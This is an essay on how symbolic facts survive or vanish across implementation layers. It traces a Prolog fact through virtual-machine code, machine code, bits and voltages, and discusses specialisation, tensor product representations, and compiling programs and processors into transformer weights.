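Programmers use "implement" in two ways. Implementing a process means arranging a structural field so that an existing processor, working on it, produces the desired behaviour. Implementing a language means building something that behaves as if it consisted of that language's structural field and processor. A machine that implements Lisp only has to act as if it contained Lisp structures, so, as Smith pointed out, the person implementing it is "completely free of any actual commitment as to the reality" of those structures.

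Smith's own language, 3-Lisp, is an extreme case. By definition, each 3-Lisp program runs on a processor that is itself a 3-Lisp program, which runs on another copy of that processor, and so on without end. No computer can run infinitely many programs, but Des Rivières shows why it doesn't have to. At nearly every level of this tower, the processor only runs the standard code of the processor below it, and he calls such levels boring. An ordinary program can run directly on a conventional implementation, with no extra levels. A program that puts its own code into the tower needs a few, which the implementation can add as needed. A user can't tell this finite implementation from an infinite tower.

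Compiling is translation from one structural field to another. Suppose that a processor *P*<sub>1</sub> would produce a certain process from the program *S*<sub>1</sub>. A compiler turns *S*<sub>1</sub> into a different program, *S*<sub>2</sub>, for a different processor, *P*<sub>2</sub>, and the translation is correct if

$$\text{surface}(P_1, S_1) \approx \text{surface}(P_2, S_2)$$

The sign ≈ means "equivalent by whatever standard matters", which usually excludes speed. For example, a compiler may translate Fortran into the machine language of an IBM 360. Smith remarked that the Fortran processor is hypothetical here, since people rarely build one. The compiled program has to behave as the Fortran program would if there were a processor to run it.

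This definition doesn't require preserving internal structure, which is what the knowledge representation hypothesis is about. The hypothesis requires a system to have parts that observers naturally take to state what the system knows (the first condition) and that also cause its behaviour (the second). Smith similarly distinguished weak models of the mind, which only reproduce its behaviour, perhaps down to the exact timing of its responses, from strong models, which also have the same internal architecture. By this standard, a compiler only has to produce a weak model of the program it translates.

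### One fact at five layers

In the programmer's file, the Prolog sentence `colour(snow,white)` is a string of characters that anyone who knows a little Prolog will read as stating that snow is white. Most Prolog systems read the file once, translate it and don't use it again. If someone then deleted the file, the running program would still print "white". The text meets the hypothesis's first condition, because people can read it as a statement, but it affects the program's behaviour only when the system loads it.

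Many Prolog systems translate sentences into instructions for a virtual machine that David H. D. Warren designed in 1983, now known as the Warren abstract machine, or for something similar. The fact about snow becomes three instructions:

```
get_constant snow, A1
get_constant white, A2
proceed
```

A1 and A2 are registers, places that hold the two parts of a question. When the user asks for the colour of snow, A1 holds `snow` and A2 holds a blank. The first line checks A1. If A1 holds `snow`, the machine goes on, and if it holds a blank, the machine fills in `snow`. If it holds anything else, the machine gives up on this fact and tries the next. The second line does the same with `white` and A2, so here it fills the blank with `white`, the answer. The third line returns to whatever part of the program called this code.

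These lines are instructions, but they can do everything that the sentence could. A Prolog system can use them to answer what colour snow is, which thing is white, or whether snow is white, depending on which registers are blank. They also contain enough information to reconstruct the sentence. SWI-Prolog, a widely used system with a similar virtual machine, keeps only the translated version of a fact, so it does this reconstruction when a programmer asks to see the fact. Someone who builds Prolog systems might well read the three lines as the fact that snow is white, while most people would see a procedure.

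A small program can interpret these instructions one by one, or a compiler can translate them further, into machine code for a particular chip. Machine code has no names in it. Suppose that the Prolog system numbers all the names it meets and that `snow` is number 57. The system might multiply this by 8, to make room for a label of three bits, and add 3, the label for names:

$$57 \times 8 + 3 = 459$$

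The check for `snow` then includes an instruction to compare a register with 459. By the same arithmetic, `white`, which is number 58, becomes 467. A separate table stores the spelling of both names, and the system consults it when it reads a question or prints an answer. Without the table, an observer would learn only that something numbered 459 goes with something numbered 467, which is about as informative as `g1(g2,g3)`.

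On a common type of chip, the comparison with 459 takes up seven bytes, the first of which is 01001000. Elsewhere in the same memory, that byte could stand for the number 72 or the capital letter H. Here it begins an instruction only because the chip reads it when fetching its next instruction. Someone who had a printout of the bits but didn't know where the chip starts reading couldn't reliably tell which bytes are instructions, let alone which are about snow.

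Below the bits are voltages. In *The Bit (and Three Other Abstractions)*, Abbott (2019) argues that a physical device can manipulate abstract symbols because the bit is an abstraction that the hardware itself implements. Circuits treat any voltage above an upper threshold as one value and any voltage below a lower threshold as the other, so small variations don't matter. The same charge doesn't always represent the same bit, however. In many memory chips, some cells store a 1 as a charge while others store it as the absence of a charge. Some computers also scramble data with a changing pattern on its way into memory. Without that pattern, an observer with a map of the charges couldn't recover even the bits.

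The table below records how the fact does on each of Smith's conditions.

| Layer | Form of the fact | Do observers naturally read it as saying that snow is white? | Does it cause the answer "white"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source text | `colour(snow,white).` | yes | only when the system loads it |
| Virtual-machine instructions | three instructions with the names in them | specialists might | yes, if a program interprets them directly |
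| Machine code | comparisons with 459 and 467 | only with the table of names | yes |
| Bits | 01001000 and the bytes after it | no | yes |
| Voltages | charges in memory cells | no | yes, as a pattern |

The last entry needs its qualification because no particular charge is essential. The computer rewrites the cells many times a second, and the operating system may move the whole block of code. It is also doubtful that a voltage plays a *formal* role, as Smith's second condition requires. Smith held that nobody can treat an eggplant or a waterfall formally, because calling something's role formal implies that one also attributes some meaning to it. If so, the voltages have a formal role only for someone who takes them to be bits.

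The Prolog program is meant to be the clearest example of the hypothesis, and it can meet both conditions even though no row of the table has a plain "yes" in both columns. The rows are several descriptions of the same program. An engineer can point to the block of machine code for the fact about snow only because ordinary compilation gives each sentence its own block of instructions. If she removes that block, the program loses that fact and no other. The block therefore meets both conditions, one of them through a translation that she can carry out step by step.

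### A compiler that removes a fact

Some compilers don't keep them apart. Suppose that a program takes two inputs, a set of facts that will never change and a question that changes every time. A specialiser works out in advance everything that depends only on the facts, and produces a new program that needs only the question. If *p* is the original program, *s* the facts and *q* the question, then

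$$\text{run}(p,\ s,\ q) = \text{run}(\text{spec}(p, s),\ q)$$

This is closely related to compiling. In 1971, Yoshihiko Futamura pointed out that specialising an interpreter to one program in effect compiles that program. In Smith's terms, specialisation merges a processor with part of its structural field.

The Prolog program that looks up colours in a list of facts is easy to specialise by hand. The steps from grass to vegetation to green don't depend on anything that the user might do later, so the specialiser can run the search once, keep the result and throw away the search. Doing this for everything that the facts cover gives:

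```
printColour(snow)       :- !, write("It's white.").
printColour(sky)        :- !, write("It's yellow.").
printColour(grass)      :- !, write("It's green.").
printColour(vegetation) :- !, write("It's green.").
printColour(X)          :- write("Beats me.").
```

This is nearly the same as the textbook's other program, which has its answers written into the printing rules. This one has an extra line because the program with the facts could also answer a question about vegetation itself.

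If the original program is given two more facts, that moss and ivy are made of vegetation, four answers depend on the sentence `colour(vegetation,green)`. Changing "green" to "brown" there changes all four. The specialised version of this larger program prints "It's green." from four separate lines, and changing any one of them affects only one answer. It still answers every question as the original does, so the translation is correct by Smith's definition. But the four answers no longer have a shared cause, and the line that mentions vegetation has no effect on what the program prints about moss.

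A program can therefore meet both of Smith's conditions before compilation and fail them afterwards, with no change a user could notice. Someone who saw only the specialised program would have no reason to think its author had connected moss with ivy.

The fact about vegetation did cause the answers, but earlier, when it caused the specialiser to write "green" in four places. If a drought came, the programmer would change the original sentence and run the specialiser again, and all four answers would change to "brown". Whether the information is symbolic therefore depends on which process one is asking about. The larger process, which includes the programmer's files and the specialiser, has a part that states that vegetation is green and causes all four answers, but the program on the user's computer has no such part.

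How much behaviour the compiler has to preserve also matters. The specialiser could discard the fact because nobody was going to change it during a run. Prolog lets a programmer declare that some facts may change, and a compiler must then produce a program that can update its answers when a drought is reported. The easiest way to do that is to keep the fact in one place. The compiled program could instead rewrite all four lines, but that becomes unwieldy when there are thousands of facts and any of them may change. This fits Brachman and Levesque's defence of declarative form for open-ended tasks.

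### Is everything symbolic in the end?

Pineda, by contrast, concludes from the layers that "all the information is in the end symbolic". A declarative language runs on a stack of virtual machines with a physical computer at the bottom, so information that is symbolic at one level can look non-symbolic from a lower one. But each step down is well defined, and every digital computer works by manipulating symbols.

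Whether this is true depends on what "symbolic" means in the conclusion. Pineda started from the AI researchers' usage, which requires a declarative language, but the layering argument relies on a weaker property. It requires only that everything in a digital computer consists of discrete tokens from a finite alphabet, ultimately 0s and 1s. This property separates digital computers from analogue ones, which represent quantities by continuously varying physical properties. But tokens from a finite alphabet need not state anything, as in a page of random letters.

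Well-defined steps between layers don't close the gap either, because different source texts can compile to the same machine code. If a programmer renames everything in the colours program so that it is about countries and languages, the compiler can produce the same comparisons with 459 and 467, and only the table of names will differ. The specialised program is a more drastic case, since both the program with the facts and the textbook's program without them (given a line for vegetation) lead to it. The statements may therefore be lost on the way down, even though the tokens survive every step.

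Pineda's own invention shows that he needs both senses of the word. He designed a memory grid with a column for each feature of an image and a row for each value a feature can have. To store an image, the machine marks one cell in every column, and it marks later images on the same grid. It recognises a new image if every cell it would mark for that image is already marked.

He tested this on handwritten digits, with one grid for each digit and a neural network that first reduced each picture to 625 features. With eight rows, on average about 99% of the images a grid accepted were of the right digit, and the grids accepted about 98% of the images they should have. He then stored two digits in each grid, such as 0 with 5 and 1 with 6, so that their marks overlapped. With 16 rows, the results were just as good.

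Each cell in the grid either has a mark or doesn't, so the grid consists of discrete tokens, and Pineda describes its format as symbolic. But one mark may help represent many images, so the grid is also a distributed representation, and nobody could read a mark as a statement. Pineda writes, in the same section as the layering argument, that the memory's contents are sub-symbolic in the AI sense. His conclusion that all information is ultimately symbolic must therefore use "symbolic" in the other sense, meaning made of discrete tokens. That conclusion is sound for digital computers, but it doesn't change the distinction AI researchers make.

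### Adding one to seven

*Some Myths of Symbolic Computation* (2022), the abstract of a conference talk, argues that a Turing machine mostly works on sub-symbols, although most people regard it as the purest example of symbolic computing. Only the strings on the tape at the beginning and the end need to mean anything. The abstract concludes that sub-symbolic computation is typical of classical machines too, and that the traditional divide between them and neural networks is "more apparent than real".

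A Turing machine that adds one to a binary number is small enough to check this on. It starts at the right-hand end of the numeral, changes each 1 to 0 as it moves left, and stops after changing the first 0 it meets to 1. If it starts with 0111, which stands for seven, the tape goes through these strings:

$$0111 \rightarrow 0110 \rightarrow 0100 \rightarrow 0000 \rightarrow 1000$$

The last string represents eight, the correct answer. The intermediate strings represent six, then four, then zero. Each is a valid numeral, but none of these numbers has anything to do with adding one to seven, so an observer who read the tape as a number mid-calculation would be badly misled.

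But the tape is only part of the machine. While it is working, the machine is also in a state that means, roughly, "there is still a one to carry", and the scanner is over a particular column. The carried one is worth 1 in the right-hand column, then 2, then 4, then 8. Adding it to the number on the tape gives

$$7 + 1 = 6 + 2 = 4 + 4 = 0 + 8 = 8$$

The whole configuration stands for eight at every step, and each step replaces one way of writing eight with another. Smith wanted Lisp to follow this pattern. He also wrote that what an expression stands for depends on both the expression and the state of the processor using it, so the intermediate strings seem meaningless only if one ignores the processor.

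We shouldn't expect to read every program this neatly. Someone had to find the rule about the carried one, and the middle of a long calculation may not have a rule that people can grasp. The abstract is right that a classical machine doesn't have to be legible at every step.

The abstract also argues that systems with local representations lack the efficient coding that people praise in classical machines. Tally marks, for example, are as local as possible, with one mark for each thing counted, so a million things need a million marks. A binary numeral needs only 20 digits because each digit's value depends on its position. The 1s in 0111 stand for four, two and one. In this respect a numeral is a bit like a pattern in a neural network.

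The likeness is limited, however, because separate numerals don't share memory cells. A machine can erase one numeral without damaging the one beside it, whereas erasing a fact from Pineda's overlapping grids would damage others. So the talk gives a good reason to stop equating "classical" with "legible at every step", but a weaker one to say that the divide isn't real.

### What carries over from one layer to another

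A system can have a property that whatever it runs on lacks, though people often assume otherwise. Smith gave the example of his reflective Lisp, which could inspect and change how it ran. He had written it for a PDP-10, a large computer of the period that had neither ability.

Smith argued that containing a description of a reflective machine, as the PDP-10 did, isn't enough to make a computer reflective. Any general-purpose computer can run a model of any other, or of itself, without the model affecting how the computer works. In 3-Lisp, however, a program that changes the description of its own running also changes how it runs. Smith compared this with falling out of a canoe and working out that he should have leaned downstream, which is useful only if he then paddles differently.

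We therefore need a separate argument for each property to show whether it carries over from one layer to another. Limits on time and memory carry upwards, since a Prolog program can't finish before the chip has done the work. Discreteness doesn't carry downwards, because the voltages under the bits vary continuously. Adjacency doesn't either, since two neighbouring items in a Lisp list may be far apart in memory. Similarly, the sentence about snow states that snow is white, but it doesn't follow that the charges in the memory cells state this too. It also doesn't follow that the sentence is illegible because the charges are.

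Allen Newell tried to order such layers with his system levels. As Pineda lists them, they run from physical phenomena through devices, electronic circuits, logic circuits and computer architecture to the symbol level, with the knowledge level on top. Each has its own vocabulary and laws, so an engineer can study one without thinking about the others. Newell thought the knowledge level emerges from the symbol level in the machine itself. Pineda instead places only the symbol level and those below it in the machine. In his revision, the knowledge level consists of what people know when they interpret the machine's symbols.

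Pineda also replaces the symbol level with a more general one, which he calls the mode of computing. Digital computers manipulate symbols, but an analogue computer uses a physical process directly, so it has only three levels: the physical phenomenon, the device, and the people who interpret its inputs and outputs as the arguments and values of a function. In his view, a physical process computes something only when someone interprets it this way.

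Neither version distinguishes `colour(snow,white)` from a comparison with 459. Prolog text, virtual-machine instructions and machine code all belong to the symbol level, because all are strings that a machine manipulates. Pineda's argument is probably tempting because someone who thinks in Newell's levels has one word, "symbol", for everything between the circuits and the knowledge, where most of the change from legible to opaque happens.

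Pineda's revision fits Smith's first condition well, since that condition is about what observers take the parts to mean. For the second condition, levels alone don't tell us whether there is anything left for the *fact* to cause if the voltages are enough to produce the word "white" on the screen.

Aaron Sloman has long argued that events in a running virtual machine can cause other events in it and changes in the physical world. He distinguishes a running virtual machine from one that is only an abstract specification, which does nothing. For example, adding a word to a document may make a line too long, which may push a picture onto the next page and so change the light coming from the screen. Lines and pages of this kind exist only in the virtual machine. The usual objection, which philosophers associate with Jaegwon Kim, is that the physical events would have been sufficient by themselves,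 so the virtual events are at best the same events under another name.

The colours program gives some support to Sloman. It will still print "white" if the operating system moves the fact about snow to different memory cells and the scrambling changes every charge that stores it. If a programmer changes the fact to `colour(snow,grey)`, the program will print "grey", wherever the fact is stored and however the charges are arranged. So an engineer who wants to predict or correct the answer needs to know about the fact. This gives a good sense in which the fact makes a difference, though it doesn't refute Kim, who could say that the fact is simply whichever voltages happen to store it.

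However, Sloman's defence covers only what is in the running machine. The specialised program answers as if it had looked up the colour of vegetation, and a user might describe it that way, but it performs no lookup that anything could cause. Likewise, the definition of 3-Lisp includes the boring levels of the tower, but the computer never runs them.

### Explanations and machines

Smith's view that "computational" describes explanations rather than objects fits much of this. A natural extension is that "symbolic" also describes explanations. Whether the information in a machine is symbolic would then depend on the explanation being given, just as whether a town is to the left depends on which way you are facing.

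That inference probably goes too far. *Computation Is Just Interpretable Symbol Manipulation* argues that computation depends on interpretation, but points out that not everything can be interpreted systematically, and that nothing can be interpreted in every possible way. A circuit that adds two numbers from 0 to 15 has 256 possible pairs of inputs, and a single way of reading its voltages as numerals has to give the right sum for all of them. A person can decide to regard a car engine as an adding machine, but she won't find one fixed way of reading the piston positions that gives the right sums.

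The observer still has a real but limited choice of interpretation. Suppose a circuit has two inputs, and its output is high only when both inputs are high. If a high voltage means 1, the circuit computes "and". If a low voltage means 1, the same circuit computes "or", because the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1. Nothing in the circuit makes one reading more correct than the other. But the circuit doesn't compute whether its inputs are different under either reading, so an engineer who needs that function has to build another circuit.

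Similarly, the machine code of the colours program can be about snow and grass or about Brazil and Lyon, depending on the table of names. But the specialised version no longer has a single part that all the green answers depend on, and changing the names cannot restore it.

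## Networks run on digital computers, and programs run on networks

Engineers almost always run neural networks on the same kind of hardware that runs Prolog. For example, the tiny network that computed the brightness of snow and coal had two weights, 6 and 4. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, a computer stores these weights as 0100000011000000 and 0100000010000000, at two different addresses. To compute the output, the processor fetches each numeral, multiplies it by an input and adds the results. The network is therefore a virtual machine, and the layer below it consists of numerals in addressed memory.

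Programs can also run on networks. Since the 1980s, researchers have built networks that store lists, apply rules and execute instructions, and in 2026 they put entire processors into the weights of language models.

### Local numerals and distributed facts

Because networks run on digital computers, Pineda concludes that their distributed character is "only simulated but not actual". Digital computers store each item in its own cells, and practical networks use that memory, so he thinks of these networks as virtual machines, with a Turing machine doing the actual computing. In his earlier paper on distributed machines, he presented this as a dilemma. Either Turing machines support distributed computation, or distributed computation reduces to local computation.

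He is right that a simulated network lacks something. Connectionists described simple units that interact only with their neighbours, but a standard program that does arithmetic on a table of weights contains no such units.

Suppose an engineer changes the stored 6 to 5. The 4 at the next address is unaffected, so the numerals are stored locally. But the network's answer for snow drops from 10 to 9, and its answer for coal drops from 2 to 1, because both facts depend on both addresses. Under Pineda's definition, which concerns the relation between memory units and the things they represent, the computer's memory is therefore local relative to the weights but distributed relative to the facts.

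A simulated network, like Smith's reflective Lisp, can really have a property that the machine running it lacks. A simulated adding machine gives real sums, although a simulated storm produces no rain, and storing information is more like adding than like raining. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that the world has causal structure at many levels, with different scientific accounts of quarks, molecules and rocks. An engineer who wants to know why her correction for snow spoiled the answer for coal needs an account of the network, because the separate memory addresses won't explain it.

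Pineda could reply that facts belong to his knowledge level, which consists of what people know, so the distribution exists only in an observer's interpretation. People do decide that one output stands for the brightness of snow, but the edit changes both outputs whatever anyone takes them to stand for.

### A sentence in four numbers

Around 1990, Smolensky worked out a general way to put symbolic structures into a network, using an operation called the tensor product. It treats a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In `colour(snow,white)`, snow fills the role of the thing described and white fills the role of its colour. Each filler and each role is a short list of numbers, for example:

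- snow = (1, 2) and white = (3, 1)
- thing = (1, 1) and colour = (1, −1)

To bind a filler to a role, multiply every number in the filler by every number in the role, which gives a small matrix. To store the whole sentence, add the matrices:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

In a network, these four numbers would be the activations of four units. To find out what fills a role, multiply the matrix by the role and divide by 2, which is the role's length squared:

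$$\frac12\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\qquad \frac12\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The network recovers both fillers exactly, though no single cell holds either of them. The 4 in the corner, for instance, is 1 from snow plus 3 from white. The method works because the two roles are perpendicular (1 × 1 + 1 × −1 = 0), so each filler contributes nothing when the network reads the other role. The matrix also records which filler has which role. If snow and white swap places, the result has rows (4, 2) and (3, −1), whereas adding the two fillers would give (4, 3) in both cases.

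With the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same method would put snow in the left-hand column and white in the right-hand one. That is a local representation, so the only difference between local and distributed here is the choice of roles. The choice affects what is lost when a cell fails. If the bottom right-hand cell outputs 0, the local version loses part of white but keeps snow intact. The distributed version returns (1, 1.5) for snow and (3, 1.5) for white, so both are slightly wrong.

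The method fails when there are more roles than dimensions. Suppose the sentence also has to record a season, with winter = (2, 2) in the role (1, 0). The matrix becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}6&-2\\5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Reading the thing role now gives (2, 3) instead of (1, 2), because the result includes half of winter. A system that rounds its readings to the nearest symbol it knows would mistake (2, 3) for winter. A sentence with (2, 3) as its thing, (4, 2) as its colour and no season produces exactly the same matrix, so a better reading method wouldn't solve the general problem. In two dimensions, a third role is always some mixture of the other two. Engineers can add dimensions, but the representation grows quickly for sentences inside sentences. If a whole matrix is used as a filler, four numbers become eight, and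 one more level makes sixteen.

### Lisp lists in a network

David Touretzky had a similar aim in the 1980s. He thought it an open question whether tree structures exist in the brain, but argued that connectionist theories would be much less plausible if networks couldn't represent them at all. He therefore built BoltzCONS, which stores lists and trees as patterns of activity spread over many units.

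A Lisp list is a chain of cells, each of which holds an item and the address of the next cell. BoltzCONS has no addresses, so it represents each cell as a triple of symbols. The list A, B, C could be the triples (p A q), (q B r) and (r C end), where p, q and r are arbitrary labels. To get from A to B, the network takes q from the first triple and retrieves the triple that begins with q. It retrieves triples by their content, so it can also find the one that ends with q and move backwards, which an ordinary Lisp list doesn't allow.

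*Symbol Structures in Connectionist Networks* (Touretzky and Derthick, 1987) lists five properties that symbols should have, including mobility. Lisp symbols are mobile because a program can easily copy their addresses. If a network represents a symbol by activity in particular units, the symbol is tied to those units and can't move. BoltzCONS avoids this problem.

Some of its machinery came from an earlier distributed network, in which Touretzky and Hinton had implemented an interpreter for symbolic rules. If (F A A) and (F B B) were both in the memory, for example, one rule allowed the network to replace them with (G A B). The network had about 7,000 units, each either on or off, and Touretzky and Hinton simulated it on a Symbolics 3600, a computer designed to run the symbolic language Lisp.

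### Compiling a three-line program into weights

Touretzky and Hinton designed their networks by hand, but later researchers wrote compilers that produce transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each word or character of its input, and its layers repeatedly update these lists. Attention layers move information between positions by taking weighted averages, and feed-forward layers work on each position separately.

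*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces RASP, a programming language whose operations match the layers of a transformer. An elementwise operation, such as checking whether each character is an "x", corresponds to a feed-forward layer. Attention corresponds to a `select`, which marks which positions each position reads from, followed by an `aggregate`, which averages the values there. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers.

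This RASP program computes, at every position, what fraction of the characters so far are "x":

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input "xacx", the values are:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | x | a | c | x |
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

At position 4, `prevs` selects all four positions, and the average of 1, 0, 0 and 1 is 1/2.

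Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns such programs into weights. It first represents the program as a graph, with an arrow from each value to whatever depends on it, and finds the values each variable could take. It translates each step separately, so `is_x` becomes a feed-forward block and `frac_prevs` becomes an attention block. It then assigns the blocks to layers so that each value is computed before anything that depends on it, gives every variable its own dimensions in the lists of numbers, and fills in the weight matrices.

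The compiled network keeps 14 numbers for each position. Twelve encode the input, one holds `is_x` and one holds `frac_prevs`. The network has four layers, alternating between attention and feed-forward. Only the middle two do anything. The other two are there because the design has to start with an attention layer and end with a feed-forward layer.

Later compilers include ALTA, which allows loops. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) describes how ALTA compiles each feed-forward rule into a single dimension of the weight matrices.

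### Processors made of weights

Tracr puts the program into the weights, so a different program needs a different network. The alternative is to build a general-purpose computer out of weights and supply the program as data. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* showed in 2023 that a transformer can do this in principle if its output is fed back as its next input. In January 2026, the survey *The New Compiler Stack* still described program size and the range of operations as significant limitations of compiling into networks. Much larger programs followed within months. In March, Percepta's *Field Notes* announced a transformer that runs programs written in the C programming language for millions of steps.

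*Loom* (Turkcan, April 2026) gives a detailed design for such a computer. It has eight layers, and each pass through them executes one instruction. Its whole state is a table of numbers with 1,024 columns, divided among working space, data and the program. The first layer finds the column with the current instruction, the second reads the values that instruction needs, the fourth subtracts and the fifth writes the result back. Later layers choose the next instruction. All 22 types of instruction use the same subtraction layer. Turkcan has run a 284-instruction Sudoku solver and a playable 210-instruction Snake game on it.

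Loom's weights never change, whatever program it runs. In Smith's terms, the weights are the processor and the table is the structural field. Neural networks usually lack this division, but Loom has it. A list of colours in its data columns would be as separate from the weights as Prolog facts are from the interpreter.

Exact symbols take some engineering in a medium of continuous numbers. A common trick uses units that output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, written relu. For a whole number *z* and a threshold *θ*,

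$$\text{relu}(z-\theta+1)-\text{relu}(z-\theta)$$

is 1 if *z* is at least *θ*, and 0 if it isn't. With a threshold of 3, an input of 2 gives 0 − 0 = 0 and an input of 5 gives 3 − 2 = 1. But an input of 2.5 gives 0.5, which is neither yes nor no. Small errors could therefore build up until the machine stops behaving like a computer. Loom stores every bit as 1 or −1, and its last layer resets any value within 0.1 of these to the exact number.

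Adding a circuit to a pretrained language model is harder because the model's layers constantly rescale the numbers that pass through them, which the constructions behind RASP and Tracr don't allow for. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) found that the scaling factor can vary more than 250-fold. Sah handles this by storing a reference value beside each number. If 7 and its reference 1 come out as 0.7 and 0.1, or as 0.07 and 0.01, their ratio is still 7. Sah used this method to add arithmetic circuits to two existing models without training. On six-digit sums and products, the models scored 99.17% and 100%, compared with 42.2% and 61.7% when the same models were fine-tuned on 12,800 examples.

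*LM2* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) describes what is probably the deepest stack so far. The Qwenputer project compiled a standard type of processor into extra layers of the language model Qwen3.5-4B, and its successor, QwenPU, ran a second, much smaller language model on that processor as a C program. The small model's weights are therefore numerals in the memory of a processor made of weights, and those weights are numerals in the memory of a physical chip. The stack is extremely slow because the outer model has to process about 25,000 tokens for each character of the story that the inner model writes.

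Chawla and Dhiman compiled a small story generator directly into 40 added layers of a conversational model, without a processor in between. The compiled generator needs one token per character. They trained it to use only whole numbers and on/off units. These restrictions made it worse at predicting text, with a loss of 1.145 bits per character against 0.894 for the small model on QwenPU. They also had to keep every intermediate value between −256 and 256, because bfloat16 can't represent all larger whole numbers and rounds 256 + 1 to 256.

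Language models can now do some of this work. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that leading models, given a description of a game and its source code, can write the weights of a network that plays it. The models first devise rules and then choose weights to carry them out. One of these networks used only 815 of its 20,486 weights, and many of its units behaved like switches. Every model scored higher when it wrote ordinary code instead.

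*Program-as-Weights* (2026) uses "compile" more loosely, for a large model turning a loosely specified task into a small set of weights that another model runs. This isn't compiling in Smith's sense, because there is no exact program for the result to match.

### Does a network merely implement a symbolic system?

Loom would not have surprised Fodor and Pylyshyn, who accepted in 1988 that a network can implement a symbolic machine and quoted Rumelhart and McClelland saying so. They asked what such a network would show about the mind.

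Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument begins with a pattern in human thought called systematicity. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A symbolic system explains this easily, because both thoughts have the same parts and the same rules of combination. A connectionist whose network lacks this structure has to explain why the two abilities always come together. If the network has the structure, it explains systematicity, but only because it implements a symbolic system. The network is then an account of the brain's wiring, and the theory of thinking is still the symbolic one. Fodor and Pylyshyn compare a theory of cognitive architecture to a user's manual, which lists the operations available for working with representations and doesn't need to describe the circuits.

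Smolensky denied that his networks were implementations in this sense. When a computer implements Lisp, the rules of Lisp completely and precisely describe what the program will do. He thought that symbolic rules describe a network only approximately, as classical physics describes a quantum system. Newton's laws work very well for planets but badly for electrons, and physicists don't describe electrons as merely implementing those laws. On this view, the exact laws of thinking describe units and weights, and the symbolic account usefully summarizes their large-scale effects.

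The matrix with three roles is a small example. Its symbolic description is that the thing is snow, the colour is white and the season is winter. But the network returns (2, 3) for the thing, which isn't a symbol, and if it rounds this to the nearest symbol it will answer "winter". Someone would need to know the numbers, not just the symbolic description, to predict that mistake. With two roles, the readings are exact and the symbolic description includes everything that affects the answers, so Fodor and Pylyshyn's word "implementation" fits.

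In 1990, Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin also attacked the tensor product itself, objecting that snow and white aren't physically present in the matrix, so they can't cause anything. This seems too strong. One multiplication produces the pattern (1, 2) as real activity in other units, which can then affect whatever comes next. An engineer can also subtract snow's contribution from the matrix and leave white's intact. But the network has to do some work before snow is available as a separate pattern, and a network with no process for this couldn't use snow as a part.

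The answer therefore depends on the network. Loom and the networks that Tracr produces are implementations in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, because their designers built them to be. Loom's last layer, for example, is there to keep the symbolic description exact. For a trained language model, the question is empirical, because it depends on how well some symbolic description predicts the model's behaviour, including its mistakes.

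Smolensky's later work allows for both answers. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues designed a language of simple condition–action rules and compiled it exactly into a slightly modified transformer. Given one example that turns "the program was translated by a compiler" into "translated (a compiler, the program)", a program in this language can transform a new sentence in the same way, even one made of random symbols. They write that symbolic theory will be vindicated if trained models turn out to contain such mechanisms. But they also note that decades of attempts to reduce natural language to discrete rules failed to capture its richness.

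### The map that compiling provides

When Tracr compiles a program, it keeps a map of which dimension holds which variable. For the input "xacx", an observer can use this map to read the 1 in the `is_x` dimension at position 4 as the statement that the fourth character is an "x". If she changes that 1 to 0, the network's output at position 4 falls from 1/2 to 1/4. So this part of the network meets both conditions of Smith's hypothesis, at least for a simple fact about the input. It meets the first condition only with the map, because the finished weights contain no names, just as machine code contains only 459 where the program had `snow`.

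Lindner and colleagues wrote Tracr to get such maps. Researchers usually can't tell whether a new method for interpreting networks gives the right results, because nobody knows what the network is doing. With a compiled network, they can check the results against the program. Writing test programs by hand is slow, so *TracrBench* uses language models to write them.

Even a little training can make the compiler's notes wrong about how a network produces its outputs. Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent, the standard training method, to compress their compiled networks into fewer dimensions. The training kept all the original weights and adjusted only a matrix that compresses the lists of numbers. The network that computes fractions worked about as well with six dimensions as with 14. A network that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layers no longer produced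 the same values. The original had a separate dimension for each place in the sorted list, whereas the compressed version apparently recorded the place as a single quantity.

A network that learns everything from training starts without such notes. In *Can You Train a Computer?*, dimitrisp describes a transformer that learned by gradient descent to execute SUBLEQ, a single instruction that subtracts one number from another and jumps elsewhere in the program if the result isn't positive. Programs made only of this instruction can compute anything a computer can. The trained network runs programs that weren't in its training data, including division and square roots, with more than 99.5% accuracy. Loom can execute SUBLEQ too, and Turkcan can say which of its layers fetches the instruction and which does the subtraction. Someone might work this out for the trained network, but training doesn't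 provide it.

In a blog post, the Poggio Lab at MIT blurs this difference by describing transformers in general as programmable computers. It compares attention to looking up a stored instruction and the feed-forward layer to a processor that carries it out. This is literally true of Loom, but it is a hypothesis about trained language models, and a researcher would have to find the instructions to confirm it.

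A trained network has an exact map to the layers below it, since every weight corresponds to a numeral and every numeral to a string of bits. It lacks a map to a layer of readable statements above it. Chawla and Dhiman's story generator has only the first kind of map. In their tests, the compiled version produced exactly the same characters as the original, and they can identify which part of the larger model carries out each calculation. But the map leads from one opaque layer to another, because the original is itself a trained network with 5.7 million non-zero weights.

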